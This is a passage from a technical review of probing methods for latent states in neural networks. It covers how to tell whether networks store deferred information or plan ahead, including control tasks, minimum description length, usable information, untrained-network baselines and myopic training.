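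Both comparisons are fair in that every model's probes had to predict the same kind of text, but neither result shows how much of a probe's success requires anything beyond the text so far. In a story about a girl called Lily, "Lily" is a reasonable guess for many later positions, and a probe can make that guess from a latent state that records the main character. Common words are also easy to guess at any distance. A probe could therefore do fairly well 20 tokens ahead even if the state contained only the topic, the characters and the style.

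Each probe predicts a single token, so the probes also can't detect information that affects only combinations of tokens, such as the first letter in the strings DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. In theory, Next-Latent Prediction requires latent states to keep this information, so the TinyStories experiment does not test one of the method's main advantages.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict later tokens in a model's own continuations of general text and compares them with a baseline that uses only how often each token occurs. It finds no sign of planning in general text, which serves as a negative control for verse, where a probe at a line break predicts the word that will rhyme. The verse probe only has to predict that later word, without detecting whether two words rhyme, and the earlier word is already in the visible text and rules out most alternatives. The negative result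 is also limited by the small sample of 1,000 training sequences, since a linear probe needs separate weights for every token in the vocabulary.

A stronger baseline makes its prediction from the text itself. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes that use a model's latent state at the end of the prompt to predict how long its answer will be. On one task, where the prompt determines the length, the probe for a Llama model was wrong by 5.27 tokens on average, compared with 150.18 for a constant guess. This shows that the model's state reflects what the prompt asks for, but not that the model has decided anything else about its answer.

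On natural-language tasks, the probe's error in predicting answer length was 57% to 88% of the error from a constant guess. In one of these settings, a regression that used only the prompt's length and words achieved about half of the probe's improvement. The model could give answers of different lengths to the same prompt, which limits how accurate any prediction from the prompt can be, and the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Its advantage over the text regression could mean that the model had computed something about its answer, or only that the model interprets prompts better than a regression on word counts does. Either way, length is only one property of the answer.

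### How far ahead does the shared information reach?

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much information a model's states before it starts writing share with its later states, without training probes. Raw states have too many dimensions to estimate this directly, so the researchers trained autoencoders (networks that compress data and reconstruct it) to assign each group of states one of a limited number of codes. One code summarised every layer except the last across the whole prompt, and another summarised the final-layer state from which the model chose a particular later token. The researchers calculated the codes' mutual information from how often they occurred together, then divided it by the largest value in each comparison.

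On sentences from a synthetic grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. Training the model to predict several tokens at once slightly slowed the decline over those ten tokens. The results were similar for a larger model with 300 million parameters.

That fifth is a fraction of the information shared with the first generated token, not of the information the model needed for the later one. The decline may reflect the grammar rather than a limit of the model. In this grammar, nearby tokens depend on each other more strongly than distant ones, so the prompt contains less information about later tokens, and even a perfect belief state might show a similar decline. One could test this by estimating how much information the prompt's text shares with the later states and checking whether it declines at the same rate.

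The same models can show a longer horizon when the task requires it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained transformers to find a path between two nodes of a graph, given a shuffled list of its edges. The shared information remained high along the path. For paths of four nodes, the states before the output shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with that of the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. The second intermediate node is one edge away from the goal, so it is also easier to find from the prompt.

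The graphs allowed better control for what the prompt contains. Each had two correct paths and a decoy that didn't lead to the goal, and the prompt listed the edges of all three. In cases where the model output one of the correct paths, the researchers compared how much information its earlier states shared with the other correct path and with the decoy.

| Training and path length | Information about the unused correct path, relative to the decoy | Correct answers |
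|---|---|---|
| Next-token, 4 nodes | 7.60 times | 92% |
| Multi-token, 4 nodes | 6.29 times | 88% |
| Next-token, 6 nodes | 1.45 times | 60% |
| Multi-token, 6 nodes | 1.82 times | 85% |

If the model had only copied the edge list into its states, those states should have shared about as much information with the decoy as with the correct path. The ratios above 1 therefore suggest that the states reflect which edges lead to the goal, although a reader could also work that out from the prompt. A path is more than a single item, because each edge must begin where the previous one ended. But all the edges arrive before the model starts its answer, so the task doesn't require it to hold one input until a later one arrives. The shared information also doesn't show that the model prepared the later steps on purpose.

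### An agent's coming need for memory

Language-model agents work on long tasks by calling tools and adding the results to their context. When the context grows too long, they may need to compress older material or recall something that has already left it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, tested whether a model's latent state just before an action reveals either need.

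One study collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 agent runs on 600 questions, and a language model labelled the points where compression or recall was needed. Linear probes predicted these labels from the final latent state of Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model. Each question's decision points were all in the training data or all in the test data, so the probes could not succeed by recognising a question. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, where 0.5 is chance.

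Several controls used no latent states, and others used the states the model reached with less context. The last three rows of the table come from a separate comparison, in which the full-context probe was a small multilayer network.

| What the classifier uses | Compression (AUROC) | Recall (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Context length and turn number | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Context length, turn number and type of tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
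| Word frequencies in recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Text embedding of recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Latent state, with only the instructions and task | 0.604 | 0.717 |
| Latent state, with the task and the last two interaction blocks | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Latent state, with the full context | 0.829 | 0.780 |

Simple metadata explains most of the result for compression. An agent needs to compress when its context gets long, and context length and turn number alone reach 0.751. The latent state adds about 0.08, but scores vary by several hundredths depending on how the questions are split between training and test data.

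Length is almost useless for predicting recall, and the latent state seems to add much more. But the state still scored 0.717 when the model received only its instructions and the task, without the agent's history. The task stays the same throughout a run, so this score probably reflects which tasks tend to require earlier evidence more than when an agent needs it. Adding the full history raised the score by only 0.063, about as much as scores varied between splits.

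The text controls use only recent text, so it is fairer to compare them with the state the model reaches from a similarly shortened context than with the full-context state. The shortened-context state still does much better than the controls, with 0.776 against 0.616 for compression and 0.761 against 0.610 for recall. The model evidently extracts more from the text than word frequencies capture. But it need not have stored anything, since a transformer can attend to all the text in its context when it computes the state.

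A need for recall resembles a relation variable because it depends on both the agent's current problem and what it found earlier. But the labels come from a language model's judgment of the run and don't measure whether recalling the evidence would have changed the outcome. The probe also reads the state when the agent has to choose its next action. A need for memory is relevant to the output at that point, so even a perfect probe would not have found deferred information.

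## Does high accuracy reflect the network or the probe?

A probe may compute some of what a researcher credits to the network. In the worked task, where the answer is a XOR b, a multilayer probe could compute the XOR from two separately stored bits, or from the raw tokens. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in its input.

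### Why mutual information does not settle it

Mutual information looks like a neutral measure, because its definition doesn't mention a probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should estimate it. If T is the label and R the latent state, a probe q with an average log loss of H_q(T | R) gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

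A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

But Pimentel and colleagues also prove that for some networks the answer is known in advance. They consider BERT, a transformer that computes a vector for every word of a sentence, and assume that it never gives the same vector twice. One can then recover the sentence S from its vectors. Since processing can't add information,

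I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

Both ends are the same quantity, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. The assumption is mild enough that even a table assigning a random vector to every sentence would satisfy it, and that table would have as much mutual information with any grammatical label as BERT has.

In the worked task, if a transformer's state differs for every possible prefix, that state contains 1 bit of information about a XOR b as soon as b arrives, even if the transformer is untrained.

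A narrow recurrent state is different because it may merge prefixes. Suppose a recurrent unit reads bits and updates its state by h' = (h + x)/2. Each new bit x becomes the first binary digit of h, and the older digits move one place to the right. With exact arithmetic, h would keep every bit. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so the unit loses each bit after about 24 steps. Pimentel and colleagues set such limits of precision aside, but here they determine whether the state still contains a bit from 20 or 30 steps ago. That is a question about the network, and mutual information is the right measure for it.

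Even then, the information may be hard to extract. A single threshold on h recovers the latest bit perfectly but gets the bit before it right at most 75% of the time. To recover the tenth digit, a probe would have to separate 1,024 alternating intervals.

Real probes also fall short of the ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared how well parts of speech can be predicted from BERT's vectors and from fastText vectors, which depend on the word alone. In English, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of 0.16 bits out of 3.61. The estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, reaching −0.13 bits in Turkish, although the true gain can't be negative because BERT's vectors also determine the word. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and conclude that researchers should try to measure how easy the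 information is to extract.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task, which a probe can only solve by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the context. They then trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

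They tested this on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks that read the text in both directions.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe gained only 0.1 points on the real tags, and it could memorise most of the random ones. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could have predicted many of the real tags by memorising each word's usual tag. Dropout, the usual way to regularise such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

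Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to other properties. They hardly work for the XOR of two bits, because there are only four pairs of bits and 16 ways to label them, two of which are the XOR and its opposite. With ten symbols there are 100 ordered pairs, so a researcher can give each pair a random label and see how many of the labels the probe memorises.

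Even so, this control detects a probe that memorises labels but misses one that computes the answer itself. Suppose a network stores two symbols separately, and the probe compares the dot product of their vectors with a threshold. If different symbols have perpendicular vectors, this probe is always right about whether the symbols match. It can't memorise 100 random labels, because it gives one answer for all matching pairs and one for all mismatched pairs. If half the sequences contain matching pairs, it would score about 58% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 42 points. The probe would look highly selective even though it, rather than the network, had compared the symbols.

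Selectivity also depends on the network in a way its inventors did not intend. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the random-tag control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They tested the usual probes and also prompting, in which they trained vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the tag.

| Probe | Real tags, GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, random weights (%) |
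|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

The last two columns differ because a probe must recognise a word before it can recall the word's random tag, and GPT-2's training had made words easier to recognise. If only the probe's capacity mattered, the columns would be the same. The two standard checks also rank the probes differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.8 points, but on the copy with random weights it predicted the real tags in only 13.1% of cases, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. The multilayer probe still reached 47.9% on that copy.

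Selectivity is hard to interpret in research on deferred information, because it may fall when a network has a good memory. If the network keeps a clear record of an earlier symbol, a probe can easily memorise random labels for that symbol. Hewitt and Liang saw something similar when they compared layers of ELMo. Probes on the first contextual layer were 0.6 points more accurate on the real tags than probes on the second, but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because they could read the word's identity more easily from the first layer.

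### How much work the probe has to do

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a number of bits. Imagine a sender who has the latent states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the states. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. With K classes, the total length of this "online code" is

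L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their latent states)

where pᵢ is the probe after training on the first i blocks.

Suppose the sender has 10,000 labels for a XOR b. With a probe that predicts almost perfectly after 100 examples, the whole message takes little more than 100 bits. With one that stays at chance until it has seen 5,000 examples, the message takes about 5,000 bits, even though both probes might end with 100% accuracy.

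Voita and Titov's second code counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the bits needed to describe the labels given those weights. On ELMo's first contextual layer, their multilayer probe correctly predicted 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of Hewitt and Liang's random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The method also removed neurons that the probe didn't need. The two hidden layers started with 1,000 neurons each and were left with 55 and 35 for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

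Accuracy was misleading on ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed a longer code (267 kilobits, compared with 163 for the real tags). For this layer, eight of ten probe designs put real and random tags in the wrong order when compared by accuracy, and none did when compared by code length.

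Code length is a good way to detect a probe that memorises its labels or performs a long computation itself, such as chaining several lookups through a shuffled list of edges. It is a weaker way to detect a probe that computes the XOR of two clean bits. A probe that can multiply activations can learn XOR from a handful of examples, so the code would be short even if the network had never combined the bits.

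### Information that a limited probe can use

A researcher can instead fix in advance what the probe may compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the uncertainty that remains for a chosen family V of predictors as the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

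The usable information from X to Y is the reduction in that loss when the predictor receives X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle, it contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

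In the worked task, let V be the linear probes that output a probability, and suppose the state holds a and b on separate directions. The probe with the lowest log loss then ignores both bits and assigns each answer a probability of 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits, while the mutual information is 1 bit. If a later layer writes the XOR on its own direction, the usable information rises to 1 bit and the mutual information stays the same. Usable information therefore reflects the network's computation, and it is 0 for the separate bits even though a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy from them.

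The family must also limit the size of the weights. Otherwise a noiseless trace of 0.01 × ab, the product of the two bits, would count as much as a strong signal. With every weight between −10 and 10, such a trace provides about 0.02 bits of usable information about the XOR, while a separate direction whose value equals the XOR provides 0.99 bits.

The amount of usable information always depends on V, and the theory doesn't determine which V to choose. Linear probes are a sensible choice for a transformer's residual stream because attention layers compute their keys, queries and values from it by linear maps, usually after a normalisation step. Researchers who train a probe with log loss and measure that loss on new data are already estimating usable information for that kind of probe.

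### Subtracting what the input already gives

A probe may also succeed because of something trivial, such as the current token. The simplest correction subtracts the score of a probe that receives only this baseline, B, from the score of a probe on the latent state R:

Perf(R) − Perf(B)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how this can mislead. Suppose a state contains only the part of the answer that the baseline lacks. If the baseline alone predicts most labels, the difference is negative, though the state contributes something new. They therefore give the baseline to both probes:

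Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets join two vectors, and the zeros replace the missing state. With log loss as the score, the difference estimates how much usable information the state adds to the baseline.

The baseline for ELMo was its input layer. For parts of speech, subtracting the baseline gave the first contextual layer an advantage of 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent gap between the layers arose because the second layer had lost information that the word alone supplies.

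The same correction would suit the maze experiments, where Pasukonis and colleagues compared a probe on the network's state with one on the current image. A network that remembered earlier views but encoded the current one poorly could do badly in that comparison. A conditional probe would still detect what it remembered.

With a relation variable, the choice of baseline and probe determines what the result means. Suppose the state just after b arrives contains only a, and the baseline is b. Neither a nor b alone gives any information about a XOR b, but a probe that can multiply them gets 1 bit from the pair. Conditional probing therefore attributes 1 bit about the XOR to the state, even though the state doesn't contain the relation. This is a fair measure of whether the network still has the earlier input. To test whether the network combined the inputs, one can use both a and b as the baseline,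 with a linear probe. The baseline then gives 0 bits, and the state adds usable information about the XOR only if it contains some combination of the two.

### What an untrained network retains

A network may combine inputs without having learned to. Reservoir computing, a branch of machine learning, relies on this. Engineers feed a sequence into a fixed system, often a recurrent network with random weights, and train only a linear readout of its state. The system can also be a physical object. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) recounts an early experiment in which researchers heavily processed measurements of a bucket of water and computed the XOR of two inputs from its state. In *Scalable platform enabling reservoir computing with nanoporous oxide memristors for image recognition* (2026), a linear classifier scored 50% on XOR when it received the raw inputs and succeeded when it received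 the currents from a physical device.

Matsumura and Haga (2025), in *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, tested a true relation between an earlier and a later input. They fed random bits into recurrent networks with 200, 500 or 1,000 randomly connected nodes, and trained a linear readout to output the current bit XOR the bit from ten steps earlier. They measured accuracy on new sequences by r², the squared correlation between the output and the correct answer. It was 0 with linear nodes but high over a wide range of settings with the usual tanh nodes, although nobody had trained the network to remember or compare anything.

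A small calculation shows where the relation comes from. Suppose one node receives two bits u and v, each with weight w, and outputs tanh(w(u + v)). As a function of two bits, this output contains the product uv with the coefficient

tanh(2w) − 2 tanh(w)

For w = 1 the coefficient is −0.56, and for w = 0.1 it is −0.002. For small weights it is about −2w³, so its magnitude exceeds the noise once w is larger than roughly the cube root of the noise level. Matsumura and Haga found that the input strength at which the readout began to work in their networks also grew with the cube root of the noise.

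An untrained transformer can do something similar. With small random weights, an attention head roughly averages the tokens before it, and the average depends on how many of the two bits were 1. A layer of neurons that receives this average can produce an output that depends weakly on the product of the two bits.

A random network can expose only a limited number of relations, as Iacob and Dambre (2024) explain in *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks*. The limit applies when the input sequence is random and the network gradually forgets its inputs. The r² values of the best linear readouts for a set of mutually uncorrelated functions of the past then can't add up to more than the number of state variables that the readout receives. The last 20 bits of a random sequence and the XORs of all their pairs make 210 such functions, so a linear readout can't recover all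 of them from 200 nodes. Accuracy also tends to drop first for relations over long delays. *Hardware-Friendly Implementation of Physical Reservoir Computing with CMOS-based Time-domain Analog Spiking Neurons* (2024) reports that, in a reservoir of 100 artificial neurons, scores for the delayed XOR fell more steeply with the delay than scores for the earlier bit alone.

In the worked task, b arrives nine tokens after a, a delay that Matsumura and Haga's networks could span. A researcher who reads a XOR b from a trained recurrent network should therefore run the same probe on untrained networks of the same size. The researcher should also try several scales of random weights, because a single untrained network at the default setting could make the baseline look much weaker than it is. In Matsumura and Haga's experiments, r² was zero both when the input weights were very small and when the recurrent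 weights were large enough to make the network chaotic.

If the trained network does better, training made the variable easier for the probe to read, but perhaps only because it made the inputs easier to read. GPT-2's advantage on random tags shows how large that effect can be, since no training could have taught it those tags. Networks can also differ substantially when their probe accuracies are similar. In another of Voita and Titov's comparisons, probes for parts of speech scored 97.8% on a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% on one with random weights, but the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits long, respectively.

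### Training on data without the relation

For a closer comparison, the researcher removes the structure of interest from the training data and trains a second network on the result. They can shuffle the tokens within each sequence, which destroys their order but keeps the same tokens together, or across the whole corpus. The control network still learns how common each token is, so its latent states are more like the original network's than an untrained network's are. The researcher then runs the same probe on both networks with the original sequences as input.

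Shuffling within sequences would not remove the XOR relation in the worked task. The three bits a, b and a XOR b always contain an even number of ones, so in any order the last is the XOR of the other two. Training would therefore still reward the control network for computing this relation, which the control was meant to exclude. Shuffling across the corpus removes the relation, but it also changes how many bits each sequence contains.

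A cleaner control shuffles only the answers at random between sequences. The control network then reads the same inputs but gains nothing by remembering a, b or their XOR. If a probe recovers the XOR equally well from both networks, its success is not evidence that the original network learned the XOR because it helps predict the answer.

Networks can retain information that doesn't help with their task. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on datasets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' latent states.

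Researchers can't always remove the structure of interest from natural text without changing much else. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses two controls that need no retraining. To find out whether a language model had seen a benchmark during training, Braun trained linear probes to separate the benchmark's items from comparable ones the model was thought not to have seen. Such a probe can succeed by picking up differences in topic or style, so Braun compared it with probes trained on randomly reassigned labels and with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets.

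For a relation variable, the surface classifier needs to be limited to part of the input. In the worked task, a strong classifier given both a and b would predict the XOR perfectly from the tokens, so no latent state could improve on it. A classifier given only b, or only the filler, would be a useful check for accidental clues.

Braun also found that the correction can add noise larger than the effect it is meant to isolate. The protocol subtracts an estimate of how readable the surface differences are at each layer. When Braun repeated that estimate with different random splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random-label scores used to judge significance. Including this variation raised the p-value of the one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The same caution applies to any score that is a difference between two probes, including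 selectivity and conditional probing. If two accuracies have independent standard errors of 0.5 points each, the standard error of their difference is about 0.7 points.

### Which control answers which doubt

The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends random-label baselines, the simplest probe that works, and repeated runs with different seeds and data splits. For relation variables, the right control depends on what else could explain the score.

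| Doubt | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised a label for each input | Random labels, or symbols absent from the probe's training data | Whether the probe computed the relation |
| The probe needed a great deal of data or a complicated rule | Description length | Whether the probe did an easy computation, such as the XOR of two bits |
| The probe combined two inputs that the network stored separately | Usable information for linear probes with limited weights, given both inputs as a baseline | Whether the network combined them by accident |
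| The current input gives the label away | Conditional probing with the current input as the baseline | Whether the state contains the relation or only the earlier input |
| Any network of this design would give the same score | Untrained networks with several scales of random weights | Whether training improved the relation or only the record of the inputs |
| Training on similar data would give the same score even if the relation were useless | A network trained with the answers shuffled | Whether the original network uses the relation |
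| Topic, style or wording predicts the label | A classifier that receives only those features | Whether the researcher overlooked some other clue |

In the most informative of these experiments for the worked task, a researcher would train several networks on the true answers and several on shuffled ones. The researcher would then fit linear probes with limited weights, give every probe both a and b as a baseline, and compare how many bits about a XOR b the latent states add in each group.

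## Was the information kept for later, or left over from the present task?

A probe can show that a latent state contains deferred information, but not why training put it there. When a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it immediately starts retrieving facts about the tower, including its location, even though the next word is probably "is". The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* takes this as evidence that models do work in advance for later words. But those facts might help a little with the next word too, in which case the model would have retrieved them anyway.

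Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named the two explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In pre-caching, the network computes a feature at one position because later positions will use it, even if the feature doesn't help the present prediction. Breadcrumbs are features computed for the present prediction that also help later ones. In a story about a girl, for example, a record of the main character's sex helps the network predict "she", both as the next word and later in the story. The network would produce this record even if it computed features only for the present prediction.

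### Blocking the signal from later errors

Training can reward preparation because of how errors flow backwards through a transformer. Suppose that each position i had its own copy of the weights, θ_i, and let ℓ_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The gradient of the total loss is then a sum over pairs of positions:

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i carry the error at a later position back through attention to an earlier one, which trains the earlier position to compute something useful to the later one.

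Myopic training removes the terms with j > i. The forward computation doesn't change, so later positions can still attend to every earlier state. In Wu and colleagues' version, later errors also still update the weights that turn those states into keys and values. But a later error can no longer change how the network computes the earlier state. In a recurrent network, the equivalent would be stopping backpropagation through time after a single step.

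Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap as the difference in loss between the best myopic network and the best normal one. A large gap means the task requires pre-caching. When the gap is small, breadcrumbs are enough, but a particular network may still pre-cache. It could lose some accuracy on its present predictions and gain about as much on later ones, leaving the total loss almost unchanged.

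To check for such a sacrifice, they train another network that attends to the frozen past states of the normal network instead of its own. This network doesn't have to prepare information for later tokens, so it can use all its computation to predict the next one. The local myopia bonus is the amount by which it outperforms the normal network.

### A sine that only later positions need

Wu and colleagues designed a task in which preparation should pay off. At step n, the network receives a random number x_n, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a flag z_n, which is 1 with probability p. The correct output is

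- x_n if the flag is 0
- sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}) if the flag is 1

The value sin(10x_n) therefore never affects the output at step n, but any of the next ten outputs may depend on it.

A two-layer transformer could compute the sine of each number in its first layer, as the number arrives, then use attention in the second layer to add up the ten sines. It could also leave the numbers as they are until the flag is 1, then fetch ten of them and compute the sum of their sines in the second layer. The second method is much harder for a small layer, which would have to approximate a function of ten variables instead of one.

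A linear probe can't compute sin(10x) from x, because the sine completes a full cycle each time x increases by 0.63, whereas a linear function of x only rises or only falls. For this distribution, the correlation between x and sin(10x) is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. If a linear probe recovers the sine, the network must have applied some nonlinear function to x.

In the normally trained network, the sine of the current number was absent from the input embedding but readable after the first layer. The sines of earlier numbers became readable only after the second layer, where they all lay along the same direction, as expected if the network stored their sum there. This matches the strategy of computing each sine in advance.

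The probe results alone leave some doubt, because an untrained layer might also make the sine partly readable. The losses in the table are stronger evidence. They are Huber losses, divided by p to make the rows comparable. The Huber loss grows like squared error when errors are small and like absolute error when they are large.

| p | Chance that no later output needs a given sine | Loss, normal training | Loss, myopic training |
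|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Answering 0 whenever the task called for the sum would score about 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing about the sum. The normal network did well even at p = 0.01, where most of the sines it computes are never used.

The myopic networks could attend to the same ten numbers, so they had the information they needed. They failed because training did not reward any position for transforming its number before a later position needed the result. Pre-caching in this task therefore means computing something early. A probe for x_n at step n would not have shown whether a network pre-caches, because x_n is the current input.

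### Multiplication and ordinary text

Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on multiplication. They used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture and wrote the digits of each number in reverse order. When one number had four digits and the other had eight, the normal network got 99% of the products exactly right and the myopic one got 26%.

They then padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten digits. For two five-digit numbers, padding to ten digits instead of five reduced the myopic network's accuracy from 39% to 5% but raised the normal network's to 99%. The zeros contain no new information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. The normal network apparently used those positions to work on the product. The myopic network's training did not reward this, and the longer input may have made the relevant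 digits harder for it to find.

The results were different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens and measured cross-entropy, the average log loss per token.

| Network | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Predicts from the normal network's frozen past states | 3.26 |
| Receives nothing from earlier positions | 5.33 |

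Access to the past improved the normal network's loss by 2.05, and the myopic network got 94% of that benefit without being rewarded for preparing. The myopia gap was only 0.12 and the local myopia bonus only 0.02, so the normal network doesn't seem to have sacrificed much present accuracy. On longer texts, the myopic network was better than the normal one on the first few tokens but soon fell behind, as it missed out on more useful preparation.

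Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters both ways, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. However, they started from normally trained models and trained each on 10 million more passages, so some of the gap may reflect how hard it is to reorganise a large model in a short training run. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments in which myopic training barely reduced performance at 117 million parameters and reduced it more at larger sizes, up to 1.5 billion, but it gives no figures.

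These 2024 results concern models small by current standards and passages of 64 tokens. In 2026, Monea and colleagues tested whether preparing for later positions competes with predicting the next token. They used texts of up to 4,096 tokens and models with 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, and gave each token two positions. Later tokens can always attend to one, while the other predicts the next token and drops out of memory after 64 tokens. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest.

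Most of the growth with size came from the extra computation. A control model also had two positions per token, but it used the same one for predicting and for long-term storage. It lowered the loss by 0.021 in the smallest model and 0.048 in the largest. The benefit from separating the two jobs was therefore about 0.02 at every size. The two jobs seem to compete, but there is no sign in these models that the competition gets worse with scale. This is consistent with the Pythia results, since a larger model could do more pre-caching without losing more present accuracy.

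### Features that spread through shared weights

A feature can also appear at a position where it is useful neither now nor later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes how this can happen through circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training changes them to compute a feature at position 50, where it is needed, they may also compute it at position 10.

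They separate the three mechanisms by splitting the gradient. For the latent state at a chosen layer and position, the total gradient is the sum of three parts:

- *direct*: the part that flows through this state from the error on the next token
- *pre-cached*: the part that flows through this state from errors on later tokens
- *shared*: the part that reaches the weights without passing through this state

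Rofin and colleagues calculate them by computing the gradient twice, once normally and once treating the state as a constant. The part of the gradient that disappears in the second computation must have passed through the state, and the rest is the shared part.

The shared part can include pre-caching at other positions. If training strengthens a feature at position 50 because it reduces a later error, that signal doesn't pass through the state at position 10, so it counts as shared at position 10. A large shared part therefore shows that the reason for a feature lies elsewhere in the sequence, but not that the feature helped predict the next token there.

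Rofin and colleagues also ablate circuit sharing by giving the network one set of weights for positions up to some point and another set for the positions after it. A feature learned in the later part then can't spread to the earlier part through the weights. Combined with myopic training, this prevents any error in the later part from affecting the earlier part's weights.

They tried these ablations on two small tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, the network reads ten random tokens and must then output the most frequent one. In Conditioned Majority, it must output the token that most often came right after an "A". If several tokens tie, any of them is correct. During the first ten tokens, nothing helps predict the next one, so any feature a probe finds there is useless for the present prediction.

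| Training | Accuracy, Majority | Accuracy, Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 99% |
| Separate weights for the two halves | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic, with separate weights | 96% | 76% |

A single attention layer can solve Majority by counting the tokens when the answer is due, so the task doesn't require preparation. In Conditioned Majority, the first layer has to mark every token that follows an "A" so that the second can count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help any position predict its own next token, so training doesn't push a myopic network to learn it.

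Rofin and colleagues also trained linear probes on the first ten positions to predict the most frequent token so far in Majority, and whether the preceding token was "A" in Conditioned Majority. In both tasks, the probes did worst on networks with both mechanisms ablated and better when either was available. In normally trained networks, the running majority at those positions came mostly from circuit sharing. The myopic network solved the task perfectly even though its training did not reward storing information for later use, so finding the running majority at those positions would not be enough to show that it was stored for that purpose.

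### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

The board game Othello is a larger test of deferred information. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flipping their opponent's discs. Earlier researchers found that a transformer trained only on lists of moves represents the board. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games. They then divided the occupied squares into two groups. A square is relevant to the next move if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. The other occupied squares don't affect the next prediction, but they may affect later ones, so a belief state generally has to keep them.

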